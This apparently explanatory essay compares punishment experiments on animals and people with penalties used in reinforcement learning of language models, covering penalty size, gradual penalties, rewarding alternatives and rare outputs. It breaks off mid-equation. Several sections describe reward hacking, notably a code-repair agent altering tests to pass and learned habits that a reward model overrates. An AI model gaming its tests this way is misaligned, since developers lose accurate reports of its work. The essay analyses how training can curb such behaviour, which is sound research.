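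A second explanation is counterconditioning. When a rat's press earns both a shock and a pellet, the rat feels the shock at once and eats the pellet afterwards. If this happens often enough, the shock may become a sign of food and lose some of its unpleasantness. This could have occurred in Miller's rats, which ran through shock to reach food. A gradual increase in intensity should help, because the rat keeps responding to the weaker shocks and finding food after them. A rat that stops at the first strong shock never learns that food follows. But counterconditioning doesn't easily explain Kamin's result if the earlier shocks came without food.

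Behavioral inertia describes the monkey data in both directions but doesn't explain them. One possible cause is that an animal can discover a change in the shock only by responding, so a monkey that has almost stopped responding will be slow to find out that the shock is weaker. Consistent with this, responding recovered immediately after punishment ended except when suppression had been complete or prolonged. This explanation works less well for a monkey that still responds at a moderate rate, since it would soon encounter the weaker shock.

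These explanations are compatible, and the experiments described here don't show how much each contributes. To separate their effects, researchers could give two groups of rats the same rising series of shocks, followed by food for only one group, and then punish a response in both groups at full intensity. If only the group given food kept responding, counterconditioning would be the better explanation.

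Escalation might also matter because animals learn most about a punisher in the first few sessions. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-lever task as the 2021 experiment to study a region of the rat midbrain whose dopamine neurons respond to rewards. In the first session, the shock caused a sharp rise in GABA, a chemical that inhibits these neurons. In later sessions, it caused no detectable rise.

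Tan and colleagues then used a drug to block the GABA signal in some rats just before the first two punishment sessions. Those rats avoided the punished lever less, and the deficit lasted after the drug had worn off. Activating the dopamine neurons directly had a similar effect. Neither treatment caused a lasting deficit when the rats received it about a week into punishment. Tan and colleagues conclude that lasting avoidance may depend on a critical window early in punishment learning.

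The comparison between early and late treatment was uneven, because the early condition used two drug sessions and the late tests used one. By the late tests, the rats also pressed the punished lever so seldom that they received few shocks and had little left to learn. The early sessions may matter simply because most of the learning happens then. Tan and colleagues used a 0.5 mA shock throughout these tests, so the result doesn't show that a weak first shock has the same effect as the drug, though it gives a reason to test that.

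### Whether the size of a penalty matters

For language models, the effect of a penalty's size is a separate question from the effect of raising the penalty gradually. GRPO's normalization can cancel a penalty's size, but the size can still change what the model learns when outputs also differ in quality.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested two sizes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. A program scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it followed the notation's rules, how easy it was to read, and how well it matched a reference diagram. The reward was the average of the three. An invalid output, such as one that the software couldn't convert into a diagram, scored −1 in one version and 0 in the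 other. These are the results on 105 new descriptions for models that had first practiced on example diagrams:

| Model | Score for an invalid output | Valid outputs | Rules | Readability | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

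The harsher score had no significant effect on the quality of Llama's diagrams, but it changed Qwen's a great deal. When invalid outputs scored 0, Qwen came to use one simple template for almost every description. The template was easy to read but broke about a quarter of the rules.

The lack of an effect in Llama may be because a score of 0 was already a penalty, since valid outputs scored around 0.8. This is likelier than Rombach and colleagues' explanation that Llama already produced valid outputs reliably before reinforcement learning. By their own figures, only 36 of its 105 outputs were valid at that stage, compared with 78 for Qwen.

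Suppose a group of four, the size used in this experiment, contains one invalid output and three valid ones:

| Output | Advantage if invalid outputs score 0 | Advantage if they score −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid | −1.72 | −1.73 |
| Valid, scoring 0.80 | +0.44 | +0.51 |
| Valid, scoring 0.85 | +0.57 | +0.58 |
| Valid, scoring 0.90 | +0.71 | +0.64 |

Lowering the invalid score to −1 cuts the gap between the best and worst valid outputs from 0.27 to 0.12, but barely changes the push against the invalid output. This could explain Qwen's result. Under the milder penalty, training pushed harder toward whichever valid diagram scored slightly better, and early in training that may often have been the simplest one. Rombach and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the harsher penalty preserved variety because different descriptions require different structures to stay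 valid. But the template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so validity didn't require much variety.

The model could have done better than the template under either reward. The template's three quality scores average 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the more varied diagrams that Qwen produced under the harsher penalty. Without that penalty, the model appears to have got stuck on a mediocre solution during training.

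These comparisons warrant some caution. Rombach and colleagues also trained each model with two separately programmed versions of the same reward. Llama's score for following the rules differed by 0.06 between the two versions, and by 0.18 when training began without the practice on example diagrams, so differences of that size can evidently arise by chance or from software details. For Qwen, the two versions differed by at most 0.02, which makes the drop of 0.14 without the harsher penalty more convincing.

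Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, compared penalties of three strengths on a model that names the emotions a person shows in a video. The scoring ignored synonyms and rewarded matches with a list of correct words, so the model learned to produce long lists. To discourage this, they multiplied the accuracy score by a factor that shrank as the answer grew longer than the correct list. If the correct list has *m* words and the answer has *n*, the factors were 1/(*n* − *m* + 1) for the strictest penalty, *m*/*n* for the middle one and log *m*/log *n* for the mildest. With three correct words, they work out as follows:

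| Words in the answer | Strictest | Middle | Mildest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with progressively stricter ones. A small decline is unsurprising, since longer answers have more chances to match. Only the strictest penalty also caused the reward to deteriorate, and Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. Under the strictest one, a single extra word halves the score, so adding a word raises the score only if it more than doubles the accuracy. A penalty well below the maximum can be enough to remove the unwanted behavior, and a stricter one may also discourage useful answers.

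Several moderate penalties can together have the same effect. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion weights to write social media posts about news articles. They penalized copying the prompt, repeating phrases, writing posts too similar to each other and giving empty answers. The model ended up echoing familiar text, including its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans attribute this to the combined penalties outweighing the reward for a good post, and they cut the penalties by 60–75%. Their figures for the combined penalties are inconsistent, and they also changed the instructions, so the case illustrates the risk but doesn't show how large the penalties must be to cause it.

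Suppose an original post scores 0.5 on average before penalties but has a 60% chance of incurring penalties that total 0.6. Its average after penalties is 0.5 − 0.36, or 0.14, so training favors a dull post that scores 0.2 and never incurs a penalty. If the developer cuts the penalties by 70%, the original post averages 0.39 and training favors it instead. The size of the penalties matters here partly because they often fall on acceptable posts. If they fell only on bad ones, their size would matter much less.

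### Penalties introduced during training

Developers can also add a penalty after the model has acquired a habit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this with a method called Dynalize. They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to write either counseling replies or short stories, using scores from a reward model. Every five steps, a second language model checked 32 recent outputs for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could propose one new penalty. A third model then checked every output for the penalized habits and subtracted 0.5 points for each one it found.

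Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that started with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, this habit grew in the same way until a penalty for it took effect, and then it declined. Across the counseling run, the rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, while the most common ones dropped to low rates and stayed there until the end.

The penalty may have been too small to remove some habits. Baldo and colleagues did not divide the scores by their standard deviation, so the 0.5-point penalty counted in full. Their reward model uses the logistic function to convert a difference in score into a probability of preference, and a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 62%. A habit still raises the score after one penalty if the reward model predicts that people would prefer a reply with the habit more than 62% of the time. The most common habits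 may be the ones the reward model scored highest. Baldo and colleagues used only one penalty size, so they didn't test whether a larger one would have removed the surviving habits.

The penalties improved the results overall. The counseling model scored 3.80 on a separate benchmark, compared with 3.37 when trained on the reward model alone, and the story model scored 60.5, compared with 54.8. These gains show that penalties can work on established habits, but it's unclear whether introducing them earlier would have worked better, because the habits penalized early and late also differed in other ways.

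### Whether a gradual increase matters

The training algorithm applies the same formula to the first penalty and the thousandth, so nothing in the update itself resembles habituation. Earlier penalties influence the effect of later ones only by changing the model, which changes the outputs that later penalties act on.

The update rule shows what to expect in a simple case. Suppose a habit earns 0.2 points more than the alternative, and the developer subtracts a penalty λ for it. If the habit occurs with probability *p* and η is the step size, the average update changes its log odds, ℓ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by

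2η*p*(1 − *p*)(0.2 − λ).

Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) and adding up many small steps gives, approximately,

ℓ + sinh ℓ = starting value + η × sum of (0.2 − λ) over all steps,

where sinh ℓ = (e^ℓ − e^−ℓ)/2. The left side depends only on how frequent the habit is now. The right side depends on the total penalty so far but not on the order in which the penalties came. If the habit starts at 50% and η is 0.1, different schedules over 100 steps give these results:

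| Penalty over 100 steps | Average penalty | Final frequency of the habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 throughout | 0.6 | 17% |
| Rising evenly from 0 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 38% |
| Rising evenly from 0 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Falling evenly from 1.2 to 0 | 0.6 | 17% |

Raising the penalty gradually to 0.6 leaves the habit more common than the constant penalty does, but only because it applies half as much penalty in total. Doubling the final penalty eliminates this difference.

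Even this simple learner would show something like the monkeys' behavioral inertia. If the penalty rises from 0 to 1.2 over 100 steps and falls back at the same speed, the habit occurs in 44% of outputs when the penalty passes 0.6 on the way up and in 9% when it passes 0.6 on the way down. Each update changes the model only a little, so its behavior reflects past penalties as well as the current one. Finding this pattern in a language model would therefore not be evidence that it shares a mechanism with monkeys.

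With normalization, if the habit is the only difference between outputs, GRPO's update depends on whether the penalty exceeds the 0.2 points the habit earns, but not on the size of the difference. If a penalty rises from 0 to 0.6 over 100 steps, training strengthens the habit for the first 33 steps and weakens it for the other 67. The early growth could spread the habit to every output in a small group before the penalty exceeds 0.2. The outputs would then all receive the same score, and the later, larger penalty would have no effect.

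Starting with a small penalty may also help. Rombach and colleagues point out that when most early outputs are invalid, a large penalty may focus training on avoiding errors at the expense of quality. Increasing the penalty gradually would give the model time to learn the task first, but it would also keep the unwanted behavior common for longer. If the grader misses some versions of that behavior, the model would have more opportunities to discover them.

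None of these four studies of language models compared a penalty that rises gradually with one applied at full strength from the start. Rombach et al. and Lian et al. compared different sizes or formulas, and Krishnan and Evans reduced their penalties after training had gone wrong. Dynalize comes closest, because the number of penalties grew during training, but each one applied at full weight as soon as it was introduced. A direct test would compare the rising penalty with two constant ones, one equal to its final size and one equal to its average. Without the second, a weaker effect of the rising penalty could be due to its smaller total.

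## Reward for the punished behavior and for an alternative

A punished response persists because it is still rewarded, so the effect of a shock should depend partly on how much reward the animal would lose by stopping. This fits two of Azrin and Holz's recommendations, which are to reward the punished response less often and to make as much reward available for a different, unpunished response. The evidence for providing an alternative is more consistent.

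### How well the punished response pays

Two studies differ on whether punishment suppresses a response less when the response is rewarded more often. According to Beecroft and colleagues, Church and Raymond (1967) found that punishment suppressed rats' responding less when food became available every 0.2 minutes on average than when it became available every 5 minutes. Holz (1968) gave pigeons two keys at once, one rewarded every 1.9 minutes on average and the other every 7.5 minutes. As the punishment grew more intense, response rates on the two keys fell by the same proportion, so the more frequent reward gave no extra protection.

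The two experiments covered very different ranges of reward rates. Schedules of 0.2 and 5 minutes offer up to 300 and 12 rewards an hour, a 25-fold difference. Holz's keys offered about 32 and 8, a fourfold difference, which may have been too small to reveal an effect. His birds could also always get food from another key. Either of these differences, or the difference in species, could explain the conflict.

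Beecroft and colleagues' own data are inconclusive. Among the rats shocked on every 16th press, those that received a pellet for every press stopped soonest, after an average of 6 shocks, compared with 10 for rats that received a pellet for every 2nd press and 11 for every 4th. The rats that stopped soonest may have been getting full, since they had eaten an average of 102 pellets by then, and rats that were never shocked stopped after about 200 to 230. With so few rats per condition, the order could also be due to chance.

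The kind of reward may matter as much as its frequency. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* (Pelloux, Murray and Everitt, 2014) found that shock suppressed rats' responding for sugar solution much more than their responding for cocaine. But the sugar group waited 20 seconds between rewards and the cocaine group ten minutes, so the groups differed in more than the kind of reward.

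The rule that connects responses to rewards also affects how well punishment suppresses behavior. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press a "seeking" lever, which eventually brought out a "taking" lever that delivered cocaine. For some rats, each seeking press had a 1 in 20 chance of bringing out the taking lever (a random-ratio schedule). For the others, the first seeking press started a wait averaging 60 seconds, and the first press after the wait brought out the taking lever (a random-interval schedule). After weeks of training, the rats had four days on which they received a 0.4 mA shock when they finished seeking on a random third of trials, though they could still take the cocaine on those trials.

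The shocks reduced completed trials by a larger percentage on the ratio schedule than on the interval schedule, in both the 72 males and the 48 females. By the fourth day, this difference was significant only in males. Males on the interval schedule had completed fewer trials than males on the ratio schedule before punishment, but they completed more during it. In separate groups that worked for food, females again resisted punishment more on the interval schedule, while males resisted it on both.

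One possible reason is that slowing down delays the reward only a little on an interval schedule, but in proportion on a ratio schedule. This can explain why punishment on the interval schedule reduced presses more than it reduced rewards, but, as Jones and colleagues point out, it can't explain the greater resistance to punishment on that schedule. In their cocaine groups, even the number of seeking presses fell further on the ratio schedule.

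Jones and colleagues suspect that habit explains the difference between the schedules. Interval schedules tend to produce responding that continues after the animal has stopped wanting the outcome, and their earlier work had linked such habits to resistance to punishment. Effort could also explain the cocaine result, because rats on the ratio schedule had to press more for each infusion. But the rats working for food pressed about equally on both schedules during training, and the females among them still differed by schedule. So rewarding a response less often may not weaken it much if the animal has learned to make it out of habit.

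### Adding an unpunished alternative

Holz, Azrin and Ayllon (1963) worked with psychiatric patients who earned rewards by responding on an apparatus. The punisher was a period in which responding earned nothing. It suppressed the punished response much more effectively when the patients could also earn rewards with an unpunished response. Herman and Azrin (1964) punished patients' responses with a loud noise, which also suppressed the punished response more when an unpunished response earned rewards.

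An alternative would reduce responding even without punishment, so to tell whether it also makes punishment more effective, an experimenter has to measure responding with neither, with each alone, and with both. Suppose a patient responds 60 times a minute with neither, 40 times with only the alternative, and 45 times with only punishment. If the two effects were independent, each reducing responding by the same proportion as it does alone, the patient would respond 60 × (40/60) × (45/60), or 30 times a minute, with both. A much lower rate, such as 5, would mean that the alternative had made the punishment more effective.

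Pelloux and colleagues used a similar design, in which rats also had a seeking lever and a taking lever for cocaine. Starting a week before punishment, some rats could also earn sugar solution, at intervals averaging one minute, by poking their noses into an opening. Once punishment began, a half-second shock of 0.5 mA replaced the cocaine in half of the cycles. Some rats received the shock for pressing the taking lever and others for completing the seeking step.

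When rats had no access to sugar, shocks for taking cocaine suppressed their behavior less than shocks for seeking it. When sugar was available, both kinds of shock worked equally well. Before punishment, rats that could choose between cocaine and sugar at the taking step took cocaine almost exclusively. Once taking cocaine produced shocks, they mostly chose sugar. The shocks suppressed taking more when sugar was available than when it was not.

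The second experiment added about two weeks of cocaine access before punishment, for either one or six hours a day. The six-hour rats gradually took more of the drug. Shock then suppressed their cocaine seeking less than it did in the one-hour rats, but only when no sugar was available. In both experiments, sugar therefore added most to the suppression where shock alone was less effective. This may be partly because a response that shock has nearly eliminated can't fall much further.

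The averages also don't show that a minority of rats made more than 100 seeking presses a session late in punishment. Such rats were more common after six-hour access, and sugar did not reduce their share. It reduced seeking only in the rats that were already sensitive to punishment. The resistant rats responded for sugar about as much as the others and, like them, responded for it more during punishment, but they kept up the punished seeking as well. Pelloux and colleagues did not test for habits directly, but they suggest that having a choice returns most rats from habit to deliberate pursuit of a reward, and that the resistant rats fail to make this shift.

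Thompson and colleagues (1999) treated self-injury by punishing it while reinforcing alternative behavior. Pelloux and colleagues cite their study as evidence that in people, too, punishment suppresses behavior more when another response is rewarded. A clinician might still want to know whether reinforcing the alternative would have been enough by itself, since that would make the punishment unnecessary. Reinforcement alone would not have been enough to suppress cocaine taking in Pelloux and colleagues' rats, but self-injury has different causes and rewards, so we can't infer the same about its treatment.

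### Learning that the alternative exists

An alternative can't compete with a punished response until the animal has tried the alternative. Sandler and Davidson (1967), in *Punished avoidance behavior in the presence of a non-punished alternative*, trained three marmosets to press a bar to avoid a shock. The experimenters then made each press produce a shock too, and gradually made that shock stronger. Once the monkeys were pressing at a steady rate, the experimenters added a second bar that the monkeys could press to avoid the original shock without producing another.

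None of the three monkeys switched to the new bar in the first 19 sessions, or 1,900 trials. Two used it occasionally, and the third suddenly moved to it in the 20th session. The study was small, and avoiding shock is different from earning food, but the order of events may have mattered. Sandler and Davidson introduced the new bar after the monkeys had settled into the punished response, whereas Pelloux and colleagues' rats had a week to learn about the sugar before the shocks began. Two monkeys also tried the new bar without switching during those 19 sessions, so a few tries may not be enough.

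### Whether a penalized output keeps its reward

The break-even detection rate for misbehavior depended on whether a detected output also loses its reward, and that choice matters even when detection is perfect. Suppose the agent that repairs programs earns 1 point for a successful repair, and the grader now catches it every time it alters the tests. The developer can subtract 0.5 points and let the agent keep the point for passing the tests, which leaves it with 0.5 points, or can also withhold that point, which leaves it with −0.5.

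In a group of eight outputs, two alter the tests, two repair the program honestly and four try honestly but fail. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Output | Score if it keeps the point | Advantage | Score if it loses the point | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered tests (2) | 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.5 | −1.15 |
| Honest success (2) | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.61 |
| Honest failure (4) | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.23 |

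If the agent keeps the point from tampering, training makes tampering more common even though the grader penalizes every instance, because the 0.5 points left after the penalty exceed the 0.33 that honest attempts average. Training also pushes about four times as hard against honest failures as it does when the agent loses the point, and on a difficult task, an honest failure is the most likely alternative to tampering. Developers can correct the problem by taking the point away, or by letting the agent keep it and subtracting more than 1 point, which also gives tampering a negative score. With either fix, they have to compare tampering's total score with what an honest attempt earns, not just check that a penalty exists.

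Pelloux and colleagues' procedure resembles the version in which the agent loses the point, because the shock replaced the cocaine, whereas Jones and colleagues' rats could still take cocaine.

### Rewarding the alternative in training

A rat that stops pressing a lever does not have to do anything else, but a language model has to produce some output for every prompt. Penalizing one output therefore always makes others more likely, usually those that were already likely, and these may not be what the developer wants.

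Suppose an agent that can't repair the program alters the tests 60% of the time, stops without explanation 30% of the time and reports that it failed 10% of the time. Without GRPO's normalization, the average change to each option's logit is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. The table compares a 1-point penalty for altering the tests with a 1-point reward for reporting the failure, when everything else scores 0:

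| Scoring | Alters the tests | Stops without explanation | Reports the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Reward only | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Both | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The penalty alone strengthens stopping without explanation three times as much as it strengthens reporting. The reward alone favors reporting, but it weakens tampering only a quarter as much as the penalty does, because the agent seldom reports a failure and so seldom earns the reward. In the first update, the combined changes are the sum of the separate ones, so rewarding the alternative does not make the penalty itself more effective. Over many updates, the two interact. As the penalty makes tampering rarer, the agent reports failures more often and so earns the reward more often. Once the agent no longer tampers, the penalty has no further effect, but the reward continues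 to favor reporting over stopping without explanation.

Developers can apply the same idea to factual questions by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *a*. A model with a probability *q* of being right scores *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, on average by answering. Abstaining scores higher when

*q* < (1 + *a*)/2.

If a correct answer scores +1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score −1, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If an abstention scores 0 instead, the model does better to abstain whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If it scores 0.6, the threshold rises to 80%, and training would discourage many answers that are probably correct. The score for abstaining therefore affects both whether the model abstains and how readily. Training can bring the model close to the threshold only to the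 extent that the model can tell which questions it will probably get right.

Abstaining also lets the model learn from questions it can't answer. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight outputs if all are wrong and receive the same penalty, but if one abstains and scores 0, training favors it over the other seven.

### When the good behavior is rare

None of this helps if the model almost never produces the alternative, as with the movie quote in Clay and colleagues' experiment, because a larger reward has no effect when no output earns it.

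The update rule shows how much a higher starting frequency helps. Suppose the model chooses between a good behavior and a bad one, and the good one always scores 1 point more. If we add up many small average updates, as in the earlier calculation for gradual penalties, raising the good behavior from 0.1% to 50% takes about 41 times as much training as raising it from 5% to 50%, because about 98% of the training that starts at 0.1% is spent reaching 5%.

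Developers can skip most of that climb by first training the model to imitate a few examples of the good behavior. They can also ask for the behavior in the prompt during training, so that it appears often enough for the grader to reward. They would then have to check whether it persists without the request, because the model may learn to produce it only when asked. Developers can also give partial credit to outputs that come close, which worked in Clay and colleagues' tests.

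The same reasoning suggests introducing the alternative before the penalty, because the squeezing effect can make an unlikely alternative even less likely to be sampled. The order may also have mattered for Sandler and Davidson's monkeys, but this is only an analogy, because their reluctance to switch presumably had causes other than shared weights and a softmax.

### When the bad behavior is rare

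Rare bad outputs cause the opposite difficulty, because the model seldom produces one for the grader to penalize. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million outputs, a training run with 100,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing one. After release, a billion queries would produce about a thousand harmful answers.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by training a second model to find the bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, has the second model imitate a distorted version of the main model's own distribution. If the main model produces output *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the grader gives it the score *r*(*y*), the target is proportional to

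*p*(*y*) × exp(−β*r*(*y*)).

A larger β (not the β that limits drift) puts more weight on low scores. Suppose a bad output has a probability of 0.1% and scores −5, all other outputs score +2, and β is 1. The 7-point difference multiplies the bad output's odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, which raises its probability to about 52% in the target distribution. Because the formula includes *p*(*y*), the second model concentrates on bad outputs that the main model might produce, rather than on the lowest-scoring text possible.

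Each training step then combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own outputs with an update that lowers the probability of the bad outputs the second model found. A coefficient sets the weight of that update. The second model's target changes as the main model changes, so the second model keeps training to follow it. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective for the second model that favors covering many kinds of bad output over repeating a few.

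The first test of RePULSe used a task where the total probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. A small model, DistilGPT2, completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier scored the result. An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs less likely but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing their probability to a much lower level, with a nearly identical average score.

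The larger tests used a model with 135 million weights, which wrote up to 20 tokens, and one with 1 billion weights, which wrote up to 100. Zhao and colleagues trained both on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers. They counted an output as bad if its score from a reward model was below −5 for the smaller model (on a scale of roughly −7 to 7) or below −7 for the larger one (on a scale of roughly −10 to 10). They evaluated the smaller model on 10,000 new prompts with five outputs each, averaged over ten training runs. They evaluated the larger one on 2,500 prompts with four outputs each, over five runs.

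RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance (the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model) and the frequency of bad outputs, at least where bad outputs were already rare. It did so even though its main model received half as many updates, because Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same total number of outputs and RePULSe's second model also has to generate outputs.

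RePULSe did better than two of the comparison methods when bad outputs were rare. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with a transformed score that penalized the worst outputs more heavily. The other applied the extra penalty to bad outputs from the main model itself, without a second model to search for them. So harsher penalties for the bad outputs that happened to appear did not fully replace a search for more.

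Attacks on the models also appeared to succeed somewhat less often with RePULSe, but the test used only ten prompts, too few to measure the improvement precisely. For each prompt, a program searched for a ten-token string that would provoke a chosen bad answer when added to the prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 outputs then scored below the threshold.

Part of RePULSe's advantage depends on the main model having almost finished learning. When Zhao and colleagues let the model drift further from the original, so that it had more left to learn, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. They expect RePULSe to outperform it again with enough training, but didn't have the computing power to check. The method may also be harder to use on a model that already behaves well, since the second model needs some bad outputs to learn from. And it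 finds only outputs that the grader scores badly, so it would neither find nor penalize a lie that the grader rates highly.

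## Whether punishment subtracts value or strengthens competing behavior

Punishment suppresses a response more when another response is rewarded, but that doesn't show how punishment works. It might lower the value of the punished response, so that the animal turns to a more rewarding one. Or it might strengthen other behavior, because doing anything else avoids the shock. Both processes would move a rat from one lever to the other, so researchers had to find situations in which the two accounts predict different choices.

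### Competing behavior and competing motives

James Dinsmoor proposed an influential version of the second account in 1954. A rat that is shocked for pressing a lever feels its own movements just before the shock, and those sensations become unpleasant through Pavlovian conditioning. Turning away, or anything else that interrupts the movement, brings relief and is therefore reinforced. On this account, the rat presses less because it has learned to do something else.

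Dunham (1971), in *Punishment: Method and Theory*, objected that there was no direct evidence that punishment strengthens competing behavior. Researchers had inferred the competing behavior from the disappearance of the punished response, which it was supposed to explain. Dunham's laboratory therefore recorded several activities at once in nine gerbils. In daily half-hour sessions, the gerbils could eat, drink or shred paper, which took up about 25 minutes. The experimenters then punished one activity in each animal with 0.2 mA shocks, repeated every two seconds until the gerbil stopped. The shocks also made the gerbils bite the floor bars, so the experimenters began recording that too.

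In every gerbil, the punished activity declined and only one other activity rose above its earlier level. The three gerbils punished for eating shredded more paper, and the three punished for shredding bit the bars more. Of the three punished for drinking, two shredded more and one bit the bars more. The punished activity dropped quickly, whereas competing behavior developed slowly and after an initial disruption, so Dunham doubted that it could have caused the drop. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because the experimenters missed the bar biting in four animals' first session and left several minutes of each session unaccounted for, so they could have overlooked an early competing activity.

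Estes (1967) had raised a related objection in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*. A shock can suppress a response quickly even in situations where animals learn very slowly to avoid a similar shock. If suppression depended on learning an avoidance response, it should also be slow in those situations.

Estes proposed "a competition of motives" instead of a competition of responses. A hungry rat presses a lever when a cue, such as the sight of the lever, coincides with input from its hunger. Expecting a shock inhibits that input, so the cue no longer produces a press, whatever else the rat does. Avoidance may develop later and delay the return of the punished response. To illustrate, Estes multiplied the response's unpunished probability by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the strength of the expectation. If *a* were 0.5, a response that would otherwise occur 80% of the time would occur 40% of the time.

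This theory also explains why punishment can fail when the animal originally learned the response to escape or avoid shock, as with the dogs that jumped faster when jumping produced a shock. Expecting pain inhibits hunger but strengthens the motive to escape.

### The two accounts as equations

*Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment* (Klapes, 2020) traces how researchers turned the accounts into equations. They started from the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after studying pigeons pecking two keys on variable-interval schedules. A bird's share of pecks on a key roughly equaled that key's share of the rewards. If response 1 earns *R*₁ = 60 rewards an hour and response 2 earns *R*₂ = 30, response 1 should make up 60/90, or 0.67, of all responses.

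Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the punishers per hour for each response, and let *c* be the number of rewards that one punisher is worth. In the subtractive model, punishment reduces the value of the response it follows:

share of response 1 = (*R*₁ − *cP*₁) / [(*R*₁ − *cP*₁) + (*R*₂ − *cP*₂)].

In the competitive model, punishing one response adds value to the other:

share of response 1 = (*R*₁ + *cP*₂) / [*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *c*(*P*₁ + *P*₂)].

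If the rewards are equal and only one response produces shocks, both models predict a shift away from the shocked response. Deluty (1976) proposed the competitive equation after rats pressed one lever more as shocks for pressing the other became more frequent. But the subtractive model also predicts that shift, and *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection* (Lie and Alsop, 2007) lists Deluty's experiment among those that did not test the two models effectively.

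The models disagree when the rewards differ but the punishment is equal. With 20 punishers an hour for each response and *c* = 1, the subtractive model predicts a share of 40/(40 + 10), or 0.80, for response 1. The competitive model predicts 80/(80 + 50), or 0.62. Subtracting the same amount from both hurts the poorer response proportionally more, while adding the same amount to both brings them closer together. The size of the shift depends on *c*, but its direction doesn't:

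| Value of one punisher in rewards (*c*) | Subtractive model | Competitive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

In the subtractive model, the poorer response has zero value at *c* = 1.5. Above that, its value is negative and the equation no longer makes sense.

### Tests with pigeons and people

De Villiers (1980) ran this test with pigeons. For three birds, one key offered about 60 rewards an hour and the other about 20, with equally frequent shocks on both. Two birds shifted further toward the richer key at every shock intensity, and the shift grew with the intensity. The third shifted the other way in the first punishment condition but toward the richer key in the others. In a second experiment, one of three new birds shifted toward the richer key in every condition, and the other two did so in two of three.

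Farley (1980) found the same shift in three pigeons across five pairs of reward schedules. Adding shocks also reduced total pecks on the two keys, although the competitive equation predicts an increase. This result is less decisive, because on Dinsmoor's account shocks could also strengthen behavior away from the keys, such as preening. In a third experiment, Farley kept the shock schedules constant and increased the rewards on both keys fourfold. All five birds' preference for the richer key weakened, as the subtractive model predicts, because a fixed subtraction matters less when the rewards are larger.

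Critchfield and colleagues (2003) extended the tests to students who clicked a mouse to gain 8 cents at a time and sometimes lost 8 cents. When one option paid more often but losses were equally frequent on both, five participants shifted toward the richer option, and they shifted further when losses were more frequent. The same five then faced losses proportional to the gains on each option. If one option pays 300 times an hour and the other 60, with a quarter as many losses on each, the subtractive model predicts that preference for the richer option will stay at 0.83, while the competitive model predicts a drop to 0.70 at *c* = 1. Three of the five showed no change. In a final pair of experiments, a subtractive equation fitted the choices of 11 of 13 participants better than a competitive one.

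These comparisons favor subtraction over competition, but *Toward a contemporary quantitative model of punishment*, a 2018 reanalysis by Klapes and others, pointed out that nobody had compared the subtractive model with the simpler equations it was built from. One of these, a flexible version of the matching law, has no term for punishment. The subtractive model performed better, but not by enough to rule out the simpler equation.

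Klapes later fitted this simpler equation and five new punishment models to data from 3 pigeons, 21 rats and 13 people. All six models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the typical subject's choices, and the simplest did best after an adjustment for complexity. With only 7 to 12 schedules per subject, that adjustment weighs heavily against complex models. Even so, the close fits suggest that rewards determined most of the choices in these experiments and that punishment changed them relatively little.

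When Klapes collected far more data from each human participant, a different equation won. Leaving out a constant for side preference, it is

log(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *a* log(*R*₁/*R*₂) + *s*(*P*/*R*) log[(*R*₁*P*₂)/(*R*₂*P*₁)],

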